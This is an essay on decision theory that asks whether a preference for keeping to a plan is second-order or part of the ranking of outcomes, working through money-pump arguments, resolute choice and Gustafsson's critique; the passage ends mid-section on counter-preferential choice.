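# Preferences for keeping to a plan: second-order, or part of the ranking of outcomes?

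## Plans, preferences and money pumps

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she wants and how likely she thinks each option is to bring it about. Its standard account, expected utility theory, consists of a few structural conditions on preferences. Philosophers and economists have long defended these conditions by arguing that an agent who violates them will, in some circumstances, pay for something she could have kept for free. One reply is that she can avoid this by adopting a plan and keeping to it, even when she is later offered something that looks better. But then she needs a motive for turning the offer down. Some philosophers say this motive is a second-order preference, which is separate from her ranking of outcomes and overrides it. Their critics hold that her ranking of outcomes already reflects everything she cares about, including any wish to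 keep to her plans.

### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a *final outcome* as a description of how things end up that includes everything the agent cares about. If someone choosing a job cares about the title, the salary and the view from the office, the description has to include all three.

A *prospect* is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A coin toss between a week in Rome and a week at home is a prospect with two final outcomes, each with probability one half. A *sure prospect* has only one final outcome.

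Preferences hold between prospects. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when she ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is indifferent, and if she ranks neither at least as high as the other, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two prospects a certain way if she compared them, so she need not have compared every pair beforehand. He also means her *overall preference*, which takes into account everything she cares about.

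Expected utility theory is the claim that one can attach a number u(o), the utility, to each final outcome o in such a way that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of o in prospect X, and each sum runs over all the final outcomes. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from four axioms:

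- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then she ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a gamble that yields X with some probability and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in the place of X.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

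None of these axioms is beyond dispute. Someone breaks completeness if they cannot rank an apple against an orange but are not indifferent between them. Someone breaks continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not run any risk of death for the second bar. The best-known challenge to independence comes from the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries. In the simplest money pump, the agent breaks transitivity by having preferences that run in a circle.

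### The dean's three contracts

In Gustafsson's version of the example, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). Two other contracts are available: an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the first carries more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean knows her preferences and lets her swap A for C if she pays him $20. He then lets her swap C for B for another $20, and B for A for another $20. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again. The example comes from a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey.

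It is easy to see how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has a similar case, in which Jay compares three jobs that differ in pay and in interest. He would not give up a more stimulating job for slightly higher pay, but he would for much higher pay. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows how extreme the pattern can get when someone compares options two at a time in several respects and prefers the one that is better in most of them. He arranges a hundred options and a hundred respects so that each option after the first beats the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first option also beats the last in ninety-nine.

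The dean's offers do not yet count against the candidate's preferences, because she does not know that the later offers are coming. Rabinowicz points out that people often lose when they know less than those they deal with, and that this is no evidence that they are irrational. For this argument, then, a *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the whole series in advance.

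Gustafsson's Standard Money Pump is a tidier version of the dean's scheme, in which only the last swap costs anything. The candidate starts with A and can foresee three offers from the dean: to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. If she refuses any offer, the dealing ends and she keeps what she has.

A− is an option just like A except that it is slightly worse in some way the agent cares about. Gustafsson calls this a souring of A. In the dean's office, it is the full professorship with $20 less. The price has to be low enough that the candidate, who prefers A to A−, still prefers A− to B. To secure this, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it. Without that assumption, the candidate could escape the money pump by never being willing to pay for anything. He also supposes, plausibly, that she prefers C to A−,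 since she prefers C even to A.

If she is a *myopic* chooser, she treats each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get. She trades A for C, C for B, and B for A−, so she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

A *sophisticated* chooser uses *backward induction*: she predicts her later choices and bases her present choice on those predictions. She starts with the last offer. If she held B, she would swap it for A−, which she prefers. Swapping C for B would therefore lead her to A−, and she prefers C to A−, so she would refuse that swap. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and she prefers C. She makes that one swap and ends with the assistant professorship at $6,000. She has paid nothing, and by her own preferences she has done better than if she had kept A.

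In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen finds the contrast between myopic and sophisticated choice in an article by the economist Robert Strotz, which Lotito dates to 1956. Strotz was writing about consumers who plan their spending over time, but the contrast also applies to money pumps. Rabinowicz reports that he and McClennen had both concluded that foresight is enough to stop the pump, and for a while this seemed to settle the matter.

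### Paying at once

Rabinowicz then changed his mind in the autumn of 1997, when he found a scheme that also works against sophisticated choosers, provided the exploiter is persistent. The scheme has three rounds. The agent pays a small charge for each swap, and if she refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round she will accept whatever the exploiter offers, because she prefers it to what she has and no further offers follow. In the second round she knows that she will swap in the third whatever she does now, so swapping now means finishing one place further along the circle, which she always prefers. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so she swaps three times and ends up where she began, minus three payments.

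Under this scheme, the agent decides what to do in the first round by predicting how she would behave after a refusal, though by her own calculation a refusal would be irrational. If she had just chosen irrationally, it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose rationally from then on. The game theorist Ken Binmore and others have raised this objection to backward induction in general, and Gustafsson accepts that it has force here.

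It has none against the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020. Suppose the candidate again starts with A, but the dean first asks for money to go away. If she pays, she has A− and the dealing ends. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and the dealing ends if she accepts. If she refuses that too, he makes a last offer of C for A. If she also turns this down, she keeps A and has paid nothing.

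| The dean's offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she foresees from refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− for A | She has A− and the dealing ends | He offers B | B | Accept |
| B for A | She has B and the dealing ends | He offers C | C | Accept |
| C for A | She has C | She keeps A | A | Accept |

Backward induction starts at the bottom row and works upwards. If she were offered C for A, she would accept, because she prefers C. Refusing B would therefore lead to C rather than A, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Refusing to pay the dean $20 at the start would therefore lead to B, and since she prefers A− to B, she pays at once. She could have had the same professorship without paying if she had refused all three offers.

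At every point in this tree, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing, so the candidate's trust in herself after an irrational move no longer matters. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose she could reach the choice between C and A without having chosen irrationally. Then she is still rational and takes C. But she could have foreseen this when the dean offered B, and she prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of her two refusals, of A− or of B, must therefore be irrational. Now suppose she could reach the offer of B without having chosen irrationally. Then refusing A− was not irrational, so refusing B would be, and since she is still rational she would accept B. But she could have foreseen that too, and she prefers A− to B, so refusing A− was irrational after all. The only rational course is to accept A− and pay.

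If an agent's preferences stay circular when a penny is added to every option, Gustafsson can lengthen the tree until the agent pays more than a million dollars. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same tree to show something more important than the size of the loss, that an agent with circular preferences chooses a course of action she considers strictly worse than another open to her.

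Two more premises are needed to conclude from her payment that something is wrong with her preferences. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that rationality is not a matter of luck, meaning that if a set of preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, something is wrong with those preferences even if she never meets a dean of this kind. Gustafsson grants that paying the $20 is quite reasonable given the candidate's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves.

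Rabinowicz, who built the first money pump that works against agents with foresight, does not think that being exploitable proves anyone irrational. He compares the candidate to someone who has good evidence that she will be brainwashed into doubting something true. A bookmaker can lead her, bet by bet, to a certain loss, yet her distrust of her future opinions is well founded. The comparison has some force but is inexact, because the brainwashed person's opinions change between bets, while the candidate wants the same things throughout.

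### Where the past might count

Both calculations rest on *separability*, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson states this principle for decision trees. In the Standard Money Pump, it is already needed for the first prediction, that the candidate would give up B for A−. She once had A for free, but under separability this does not affect what she should do once A is out of reach.

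The Upfront Money Pump relies on separability when the agent is offered C for A. Her preference for C over A implies that she would take C only if nothing else about her situation counts, neither the two offers she has turned down to get this far nor any intention she may have formed to keep A.

If the candidate could rely on herself to refuse C, the offer of B would amount to a choice between B and A, and she would refuse it because she prefers A. The demand for $20 would amount to a choice between A− and A, and she would refuse that too. Her ordinary preferences are therefore enough to explain the first two refusals, as long as she predicts that she will refuse C.

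*Resolute choice* is the policy of acting on the plan one has adopted, even when one would have chosen otherwise without it. Gustafsson traces it to a 1985 paper by McClennen, who discussed it at length in his 1990 book. A resolute candidate in the Upfront Money Pump can adopt the plan "refuse every offer". She turns down A−, B and C in turn and leaves with the full professorship at $5,000 and all her money, so the policy does protect her from the pump.

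McClennen had a wider purpose than defeating money pumps. In the chapter *Connections*, he describes his problem as one of consistency over time for an agent who does not evaluate her options as expected utility theory requires. If her preferences violate independence, she may come to want to depart from a plan that she was right to prefer at the outset. McClennen believed that sophisticated choosers could already escape the money pumps known at the time, and he can hardly have had in mind the decision tree that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published thirty years later. But resolute choice applies to that tree too.

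It is not obvious why the candidate should adopt this plan rather than another. At the outset she can plan for A, A−, B or C, but she prefers some other option to each: C to A, A to both A− and B, and B to C. If she may choose an option only when she prefers no available alternative to it, she cannot rationally adopt any plan. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, under which she must reject an option only if some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rules out A−, because she prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option she ranks below A−, but it leaves A, B and C. She may therefore plan to refuse every offer, but she is not required to.

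Rabinowicz draws a related distinction between benign and vicious circles of preference. A circle is benign if the agent can still judge at least one option worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if she cannot. Resolute choice helps only when the circle is benign, because an agent with a vicious circle has no good plan to keep to.

Making a plan without the resolve to keep it is not enough either. Naive choice is Gustafsson's name for pursuing the most attractive prospect without asking whether one will later abandon the plan. In the Standard Money Pump, a naive chooser may plan to get B. She gets it after two swaps, is then offered A−, prefers it, and pays.

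Rabinowicz agrees that no one can exploit a resolute chooser. But he denies that rationality requires resolute choice, because he thinks an action's rationality should be judged by the agent's situation when she acts. McClennen claims that resolute choice is a defensible policy, and one could accept that claim while sharing Rabinowicz's doubt that rationality requires it.

It is harder for either of them to explain what the candidate is thinking at the last offer. By then she has refused to pay and has refused B, so only A and C remain. She prefers C, neither option costs her anything, and the dean can no longer get the $20 from her.

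She might act against her preference, but Gustafsson thinks this plainly irrational, since an overall preference already takes into account everything she cares about. Or she might revise her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she now ranks A above C. This saves her money, but if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the dean's pump, she has more or less conceded that something was wrong with them. She could also make herself unable to accept, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but that would require a further option at the start that the dean's decision tree does not contain.

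A more promising idea is that she has a second-order preference for keeping to her plans, which leaves her ranking of the contracts unchanged. Whether that description is right depends on what could move her to refuse the last offer if she still prefers C to A and is still free to take C.

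## A second-order preference for keeping to a plan

In its original sense, a second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Philosophers and economists introduced the idea, before it was used in the debate about money pumps, to describe people who are at odds with their own wants, such as a smoker who wishes he did not like smoking. Writers on plans also use the term more loosely, for a preference about how one chooses. The candidate's wish to keep to her plan is second-order only in this looser sense.

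### Preferences about preferences

In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in the structure of their wills. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. Frankfurt thought that only human beings also have second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain first-order desire. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), an article on his theory, describes two forms of second-order desire. In the first, someone wants to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. In the second, someone wants a desire to be his *will*, meaning the desire that actually leads him to act. An unwilling addict craves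 the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to be the one he acts on.

The addict may still take the drug. His second-order desire favours one of his conflicting first-order desires, but Frankfurt's definition doesn't guarantee that he will act on that one. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire in the conflict.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher known for his work on decision theory, treated the idea formally in *Preferences Among Preferences* (1974). Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes his main device, a connective written "Pref" that joins two sentences, much as "implies" does. Let S stand for "I smoke". A man who prefers smoking to not smoking can then report

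S Pref not-S.

This line is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref". If the man wishes he preferred not to smoke, he can add

(not-S Pref S) Pref (S Pref not-S).

The two lines are consistent because the first ranks smoking against not smoking, while the second ranks two states of the man's mind. He would contradict himself only if he also reported "not-S Pref S". Both lines use the same connective, so the notation doesn't give his preference about his preferences any special authority over his preference for smoking.

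The economist Amartya Sen came to the subject through a complaint about economics, made in his 1977 article *Rational Fools* and excerpted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Economists give a person one preference ordering, he complains, and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do and describe what he chooses. Someone who has no use for the distinctions between these four things may be consistent in his choices, but Sen thinks he must be "a bit of a fool".

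Sen's remedy was to let people rank whole orderings. Suppose a woman chooses between meat, fish and vegetables. There are six ways to put three dishes in strict order. Her own order has meat first and vegetables last, but she may rank an order with vegetables first above the other five, because she would rather have a vegetarian's tastes. Sen suggested that a moral outlook can take the form of such a ranking of rankings, though he left it unclear how much authority it has over choice. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, later formalised the part of Sen's critique aimed at the assumption that people's choices consistently maximise utility.

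Sen's complaint gives some general support for separating the candidate's attachment to her plans from her ranking of the contracts. If one ordering cannot serve every purpose economists use it for, perhaps an agent's ordinary ranking need not account for her steadfastness either. But Sen was objecting to the use of a single ordering for several purposes, and Gustafsson uses overall preference only to settle what it is rational for the agent to choose.

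### Caring how one chooses

The candidate could have a preference of the kind Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen describe. Having planned to keep the full professorship (A), she might wish she preferred it to the assistant professorship (C). Her wish would come true if her preferences changed, even if the dean never made another offer. But her preferences might not change, in which case she would still prefer C and presumably take it.

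A *steadfastness preference* is a preference for acting on the plan one has adopted, because one has adopted it. The candidate satisfies it by turning down C because she had planned to. She may think it sensible to prefer C to A and have no wish to change that ranking. She cares about how her conduct relates to her earlier decision. If "second-order" meant only "about preferences", her steadfastness preference would be as first-order as a preference for keeping promises.

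If the candidate's preference for keeping to her plan is like the unwilling addict's desire about which of his desires should win, there must be a first-order desire that it favours. She wants prestige, which favours A, and money, which favours C. If she simply wanted her desire for prestige to win, she would refuse C whether or not she had ever made a plan. For the plan to make a difference, she must want her desire to keep to it to win, which means she already has a first-order desire to keep to it.

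People often stick to their plans by refusing to reconsider them. The philosopher Richard Holton built an account of resolutions on this idea in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), and Liberman describes and criticises that account in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016). Holton starts from the claim that temptation often works by changing people's judgement. A smoker who has decided to give up usually comes to think that this one cigarette would be all right before he lights it. One reason is that he expects to give in and finds it uncomfortable to believe both that he will smoke and that he ought not to, so he stops believing that he ought not to.

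Holton therefore takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions. The smoker intends not to smoke, and he intends not to let anything deflect that intention. As long as he does not reopen the question of whether to smoke, nothing prompts him to change his judgement. Keeping the question closed takes willpower, which Holton regards as a skill or faculty that people can strengthen by exercise and exhaust by overuse.

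Liberman doubts that the extra intention helps. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Temptation makes it seem to the smoker that he has a reason to smoke.
2. If a rational person seems to have a reason to pursue some end, and there is only one rationally permissible way to achieve it, he will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way.
3. It is irrational to smoke while intending not to, so the only rational way to smoke is to reconsider the intention not to. The smoker therefore seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider it.
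4. It is just as irrational to reconsider that intention while intending not to reconsider it. He therefore seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider the second intention as well.

The temptation is just as strong against the second intention, and adding a third to protect the second would not help. Liberman grants that a smoker may sometimes have more willpower to keep one intention than the other, but she sees no reason to expect this in general.

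Liberman proposes that someone who makes a resolution has both an intention and a second-order desire not to reconsider it. Her proposal avoids the argument because people often act against their desires without being irrational, as when someone goes to work despite wanting to spend the day at the beach. It also explains why some resolutions are stronger than others. If a man has resolved not to drink at a party but hardly cares whether he keeps the resolution, a mass-produced lager may make him break it. If he cares a great deal, he may turn down even an unusual craft beer. Liberman treats the desire as necessary for having a resolution but not sufficient for keeping it, so she can allow that keeping it also takes effort.

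Holton had considered a simpler view of this type, on which strong-willed people just have a strong desire to be resolute. He thought this view made a fetish of resoluteness and misdescribed the experience of resisting temptation, which feels like a struggle rather than one desire defeating another. Liberman answers the fetishism objection by pointing out that people can value resoluteness because it helps them carry out plans they endorse. They can also desire to be resolute about a particular intention that they have independent reasons to act on.

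Her account gives a desire roughly the role the candidate needs it to play, but it solves a different problem. Liberman and Holton are both concerned with people whose judgement may shift, whereas the candidate preferred C to A before the dean said anything and still does when he makes his last offer. She would also find it hard to keep the question closed, since the dean is asking her whether she would like contract C. Sarah Paul, whom Liberman cites, similarly objects to Holton that a tempted person already has a proposal in mind and so already faces the practical question. With a preference for steadfastness, the candidate could consider the dean's question and still answer no.

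### The second-order approach at the last offer

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute. In one, the Second-Order Approach, an agent who adopts a plan keeps her first-order preferences but also has a second-order preference for steadfastness, which motivates her to follow the plan at every later choice. If she revised her first-order preferences instead, she would no longer prefer C to A, so the second-order preference would have nothing to override. If adopting the plan made her unable to deviate from it, she would not need a motive for keeping to it. If she kept to the plan only where she did not prefer to deviate, as in his Conservative Approach, she would accept C at the dean's last offer in the Upfront Money Pump.

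Gustafsson illustrates the second-order approach with the Standard Money Pump. In the last of its three swaps, the candidate trades the associate professorship (B) for A−, the full professorship with $20 less. Suppose she planned to make the first two swaps and then keep B. After she has made them, the dean offers her A−. She prefers A− to B, but accepting would break her plan. If her steadfastness preference overrides her preference for A−, she refuses and keeps B, and the dean gets nothing, whereas a naive chooser with the same plan would have accepted and paid him.

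Gustafsson's own illustration uses a slightly different motive. He supposes that the agent has a second-order preference for not being exploited, which counts against A− because she could have had A if she had chosen otherwise earlier. This *anti-exploitation preference* is a preference for not paying for what one could have kept for free. It often, but not always, favours the same choice as a steadfastness preference.

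| Money pump | Her plan | Last offer | A steadfastness preference favours | An anti-exploitation preference favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Swap twice, then keep B | A− for B | Refusing | Refusing |
| Standard | Accept every offer | A− for B | Accepting | Refusing |
| Standard | None | A− for B | Neither | Refusing |
| Upfront | Refuse every offer | C for A | Refusing | Neither |

If an agent had planned to accept every offer, she would have to let the dean exploit her to remain steadfast. The plan would be bad, but steadfastness alone gives her no reason to abandon it. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate can take C at the last offer without paying anything, so an anti-exploitation preference gives her no reason to turn C down. Only steadfastness could motivate her to do so.

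Foresight complicates Gustafsson's illustration further. A sophisticated chooser never reaches the last offer in the Standard Money Pump, because she stops at C. Suppose she also has an overriding anti-exploitation preference and knows it. She predicts that she would refuse to swap B for A−. She therefore predicts that she would swap C for B, since she would then keep B, which she prefers to C. This makes her first choice one between A and B, and she keeps A because she prefers it. Without the extra preference, the dean still could not have exploited her in this tree, and she would have ended up with C, which she prefers to A.

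Gustafsson says that at the last offer the agent prefers A− to B, but prefers B to "A−-when-you-could-have-had-A". The latter preference ranks two outcomes, one of which includes some of its history. It is not about her preferences, or even directly about how she chooses. "A−" alone is a *coarse outcome*, described only by what she ends up holding. If she also cares whether she could have had A for free, a description of everything she cares about has to mention that. So the example meant to show a second-order preference at work already contains an ordinary preference between more finely described outcomes.

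Someone who favours the second-order approach could reply that the agent ranks the contracts in one way and separately wants not to be exploited, and that these two attitudes together lead her to choose B. The comparison, with its longer description of A−, is then just a convenient way of stating what she ends up choosing. This is a fair reply, but anyone who gives it has to explain how the two attitudes combine.

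### What "overrides" could mean

Gustafsson says that the second-order preference "trumps" the others. One way it could do this is by having *absolute priority*. The agent first compares her options by whether they keep to the plan, and she considers the contracts only to break ties. Let k(X) be 1 if option X keeps to the plan and 0 if it does not. She then chooses X over Y when

k(X) > k(Y), or k(X) = k(Y) and she prefers X to Y as contracts.

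At the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, refusing has value 1 and accepting has value 0, so she refuses. She would still refuse if the dean doubled the salary in contract C, which is an obvious drawback of the rule.

A less rigid agent would give steadfastness a *large finite weight*, so that it counts for a lot but other things can outweigh it. For an agent with a utility function u, the natural way to do this is to add a fixed amount w to the utility of any outcome she reaches by keeping to her plan. But the candidate has no utility function over the contracts, because her preferences are circular and no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). She can still compare two options at a time in terms of money, and she has only two options at the last offer.

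Suppose that she would pay up to $200 to swap B for A, that keeping to her plan is worth $100 to her, and that she can weigh these amounts against each other. If the dean charges $20 for the swap, it is still worth $180 to her, which is more than $100, so she breaks her plan and pays. If he charges $120, the swap is worth only $80 and she refuses. Her steadfastness has lowered the most he can charge from just under $200 to just under $100. To be safe from him at any price, she would have to value keeping to her plan at $200 or more, but at anything over $200 she would refuse the swap even if it were free.

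The third possibility is a *filter*, which removes some options before the agent compares the rest. The candidate removes every option that would break her plan. At the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, only A remains, so her preference for C over A doesn't affect her choice. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, describes a similar attitude to social rules, a commitment to treat them as "setting real constraints on choice". He contrasts it with the standard theory of rational choice, which in his view allows a rule to be no more than a "maxim". An agent who filters her options in this way is still able to take C, but she has excluded it from consideration.

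The filter and absolute priority lead to the same choice whenever at least one option clearly keeps to the plan, but they can differ when none does. Suppose the dean withdraws contract A before his last offer, leaving the candidate with B and C. With absolute priority, the two options tie on steadfastness and she takes B, which she prefers. The filter rules out both, so she needs a further rule to choose. The two also explain her refusal of C in the original case differently. With absolute priority, she wants to keep to her plan more than she wants C. With a filter, she need not want to keep to it at all, which makes her hard to distinguish from someone who simply acts against her preference.

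In Gustafsson's definition, the second-order preference motivates the agent to act on her plan at all later choices. A modest weight does not guarantee this, as the dean's $20 offer shows. The preference would need to have absolute priority, act as a filter, or carry enough weight to exceed the value of anything the dean might offer. If its weight is finite, it is also harder to see why steadfastness should count as second-order, since she would trade it off against money just as she does prestige.

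### What McClennen held

Gustafsson cites McClennen for three of the six approaches. For the second-order approach, he cites page 239 of McClennen's 1997 article *Pragmatic Rationality and Rules*. For two rival approaches, he cites McClennen's 1985 and 1990 work for the view that a resolute agent revises her preferences, and a 2009 text for the view that her final outcomes include whether she kept to her plan.

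The philosopher Adrian Piper discusses the 1997 article in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. She reports that McClennen mentions, in a footnote on page 239, people who care about making their choices fit their earlier ones. On page 215 he mentions someone who simply has "a preference for acting subject to the constraints of such rules". These people have steadfastness preferences, or something very close to them. According to Piper, McClennen describes this case only to dismiss it.

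Piper thinks he was right to do so. Whether someone has such a preference depends on arbitrary facts about her, and if she has it, she needs no special motivation to be resolute. She would maximise her utility just by keeping to her plan, since consistency is one of the things she values. Piper here treats the preference for consistency as part of what determines the agent's utility, as critics of the second-order approach also think we should.

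McClennen's own case for resolute choice was pragmatic. As Piper reports it, he argued that planning lets a person coordinate her actions over time, and so save scarce resources that she values both when she plans and when she acts. Keeping a resolve is justified when she can see, at both times, that breaking it would leave her worse off, or when she prefers keeping it to being in conflict with herself.

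Piper illustrates the argument with Irene, who wants to diet later but expects to abandon the diet when the time comes, so she is inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Piper scores each outcome by how well it serves Irene's interests at each of the two times.

| | Stick to the diet | Have her jaw wired shut | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she makes the plan | 5 | 4 | 1 |
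| Irene when it is time to diet | 3 | 1 | 5 |

At both times, Irene does better by sticking to the diet than by having her jaw wired. If she can rely on her resolve, she doesn't need the dentist. When it is time to diet, she would still most like to give up, but she knows that her earlier self would have gone to the dentist if she had expected this. Piper thinks she may stick to the diet out of gratitude and relief. Irene does not need to value steadfastness for its own sake, because at both times she prefers what she gets through resolve to what she would have had without it.

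The candidate in the Upfront Money Pump is in a similar position. Paying the dean $20 at the start is like going to the dentist, and at both the start and the end she prefers keeping A to paying for it. But when Irene makes her plan, abandoning the diet is the outcome she likes least, whereas the candidate already prefers C to A when she plans to keep A. Her earlier self, comparing the two contracts, would not have objected to her later taking C. The harm comes from her predicting that she will take it, which leads her to pay the dean at the start. McClennen's argument therefore gives her a good reason to want to be resolute when the dealing begins. It is less clear that it gives her a reason to refuse C once she has got through the first two offers.

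If Piper's account of the 1997 article is accurate, McClennen described an agent with a steadfastness preference but did not base his argument on her. Piper quotes him as grounding resolute choice in "pragmatic considerations", and says that he resisted separating the two. He also held that weakness of will can be understood as a "sign of imperfect rationality" (p. 236 of the same article, quoted by Piper). On this view, when a person gives up a good plan, her mistake is bad reasoning, not the lack of a taste for consistency. The second-order approach is therefore better treated as a separate position than as McClennen's theory.

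Piper argues instead that it can be right to keep a resolve even when doing so does not maximise utility. In her example, Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital, but when the time comes she is inclined to pay a limousine service to take him, which would burden her less overall. Nothing else has changed, and she has learned nothing new. Piper thinks that Phoebe still has a reason to drive him herself, because acting on her earlier resolve helps to preserve a unified and coherent self, and this good justifies the extra burden. The candidate could give the same reason for turning down C. But if a coherent self is a good that Phoebe or the candidate cares about, an expected utility theorist will ask why Piper left it out of the utility calculation.

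## The objection that the axioms cover everything the agent cares about

An expected utility theorist could ask the same questions about the candidate that they would ask Piper about Phoebe. If the candidate cares about keeping to her plan, her overall preference should already reflect this. Gustafsson makes this objection to the second-order approach and credits it to the philosopher Katie Steele, citing her 2007 thesis and 2018 chapter.

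### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises, from which two conclusions follow:

1. A final outcome describes everything the agent cares about.
2. The axioms of expected utility theory apply to her overall preference, which takes into account everything she cares about.
3. An agent who wants to honour her earlier commitments cares about whether she honours them.
4. So final outcomes record whether she honoured them, and her overall preference already reflects her wish to do so.
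5. So there is no need to give her a second-order preference as well.

The first two premises come from Gustafsson's definitions. Steele herself states something close to the first in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which she wrote with H. Orri Stefánsson. They write that a good model of preference is "supposedly" one whose descriptions of outcomes and options capture everything that matters to the agent. But they say this to raise the worry that if a theorist may always add more detail to the outcomes, then perhaps no pattern of choice can violate the axioms. The worry is about which details a theorist may add, and the argument above does not require settling that yet.

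The third premise is hard to deny if the agent would turn down a better contract to keep to her plan. She might keep to it out of habit, without caring whether she did. But then she would have no steadfastness preference of any order, so this possibility would not help the second-order approach.

The conclusion means that the candidate can no longer say she prefers contract C to A overall and has a separate motive that outranks this preference. She prefers C as a contract, but prefers to refuse it once she takes her plan into account. This does not imply that she is irrational or that the dean can exploit her. If she cares enough about her plan, she will still refuse C at the last offer.

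### Two meanings of "first-order"

According to Gustafsson, a wish to honour commitments belongs in the agent's "overall, first-order preferences", and the axioms apply to those. If this is shortened to "the axioms apply only to first-order preferences", people could use the phrase to argue for opposite conclusions.

Someone defending the second-order approach could classify preferences by what they are about, counting preferences between contracts or holidays as first-order but not preferences about how one chooses. The axioms would then not apply to the candidate's steadfastness, which could override her ranking of the contracts without having to be part of it.

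The critic means that the axioms apply to the agent's ranking after she has taken everything into account. This ranking is first-order because it is a ranking of prospects, but the agent's reasons for it can be about anything. For example, someone ranking two flats may prefer the smaller one partly for a reason about herself, that she would like to be a person who lives modestly.

The argument depends on the critic's reading. If "first-order" only describes what a preference is about, the candidate's wish to honour her commitments might stay outside the ranking that the axioms govern, and the fourth step would not follow. On the critic's reading the step does follow, but only because of the word "overall", so Gustafsson could leave out "first-order" without changing the argument.

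The defender's reading would not help much, because the candidate's ranking of the contracts would still be circular and the axioms would still apply to it. The candidate would also still have to choose between A and C. If both her taste for C and her attachment to the plan affect that choice, the critic can ask which option she favours taking both into account, and the answer will be her overall preference.

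If the preference for steadfastness is part of the ranking of outcomes, the axioms also apply to it. Suppose the candidate gives steadfastness absolute priority. She ranks keeping to her plan and having the full professorship first, the same outcome with $20 less second, and breaking her plan last. This ranking violates continuity, because she prefers the second outcome for certain to a gamble between the best and the worst that carries any chance of the worst, even one in a billion.

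In Gustafsson's Lexi-Pessimist Pump, such an agent starts with a gamble that is almost certain to give her the best outcome, and she can pay a fixed amount to make that outcome certain. She pays it however small the risk is. Gustafsson accepts that this falls a little short of a money pump, because the agent gets something for her money. Steele and Stefánsson describe the same problem for absolute moral prohibitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If avoiding killing an innocent person takes priority over everything else, a great many ordinary acts look forbidden, since each carries some small chance of killing someone.

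### Inside the ranking or against it

The objection leaves the second-order approach with a dilemma. Suppose the candidate's wish to keep to her plan leads her to refuse C. If the wish makes her prefer refusing C overall, then it is part of her overall preference and the second order is redundant. If it does not, then she acts against her overall preference, which is for C.

She might try to avoid both by saying that her two attitudes don't combine. She likes C better as a contract and likes refusing better as a way of keeping to her plan, but she has no view on which matters more. She then has a preferential gap between the two options, so she can either keep to her plan or accept C without acting against any overall preference. This means that when the dean offers her B, she can't be sure that refusing it will leave her with A. She also avoids violating one axiom only by violating another,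 completeness.

Gustafsson calls keeping to a plan against one's overall preference the Counter-Preferential Approach. He thinks it is irrational, again on Steele's premise that an agent's preferences capture everything she cares about, but he limits this charge to agents with finitely many options.

That limit does not quite cover the candidate. If the dean offered her all three contracts at once, she would have to choose against one of her preferences. But at the last offer she has only two options, and she can easily take the one she prefers.

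### Following a plan one prefers to abandon

Gustafsson cites the philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak as defenders of counter-preferential choice. They defend it for different reasons. Gauthier's reason is easiest to see in a story from Hume, which *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) presents as a decision tree.

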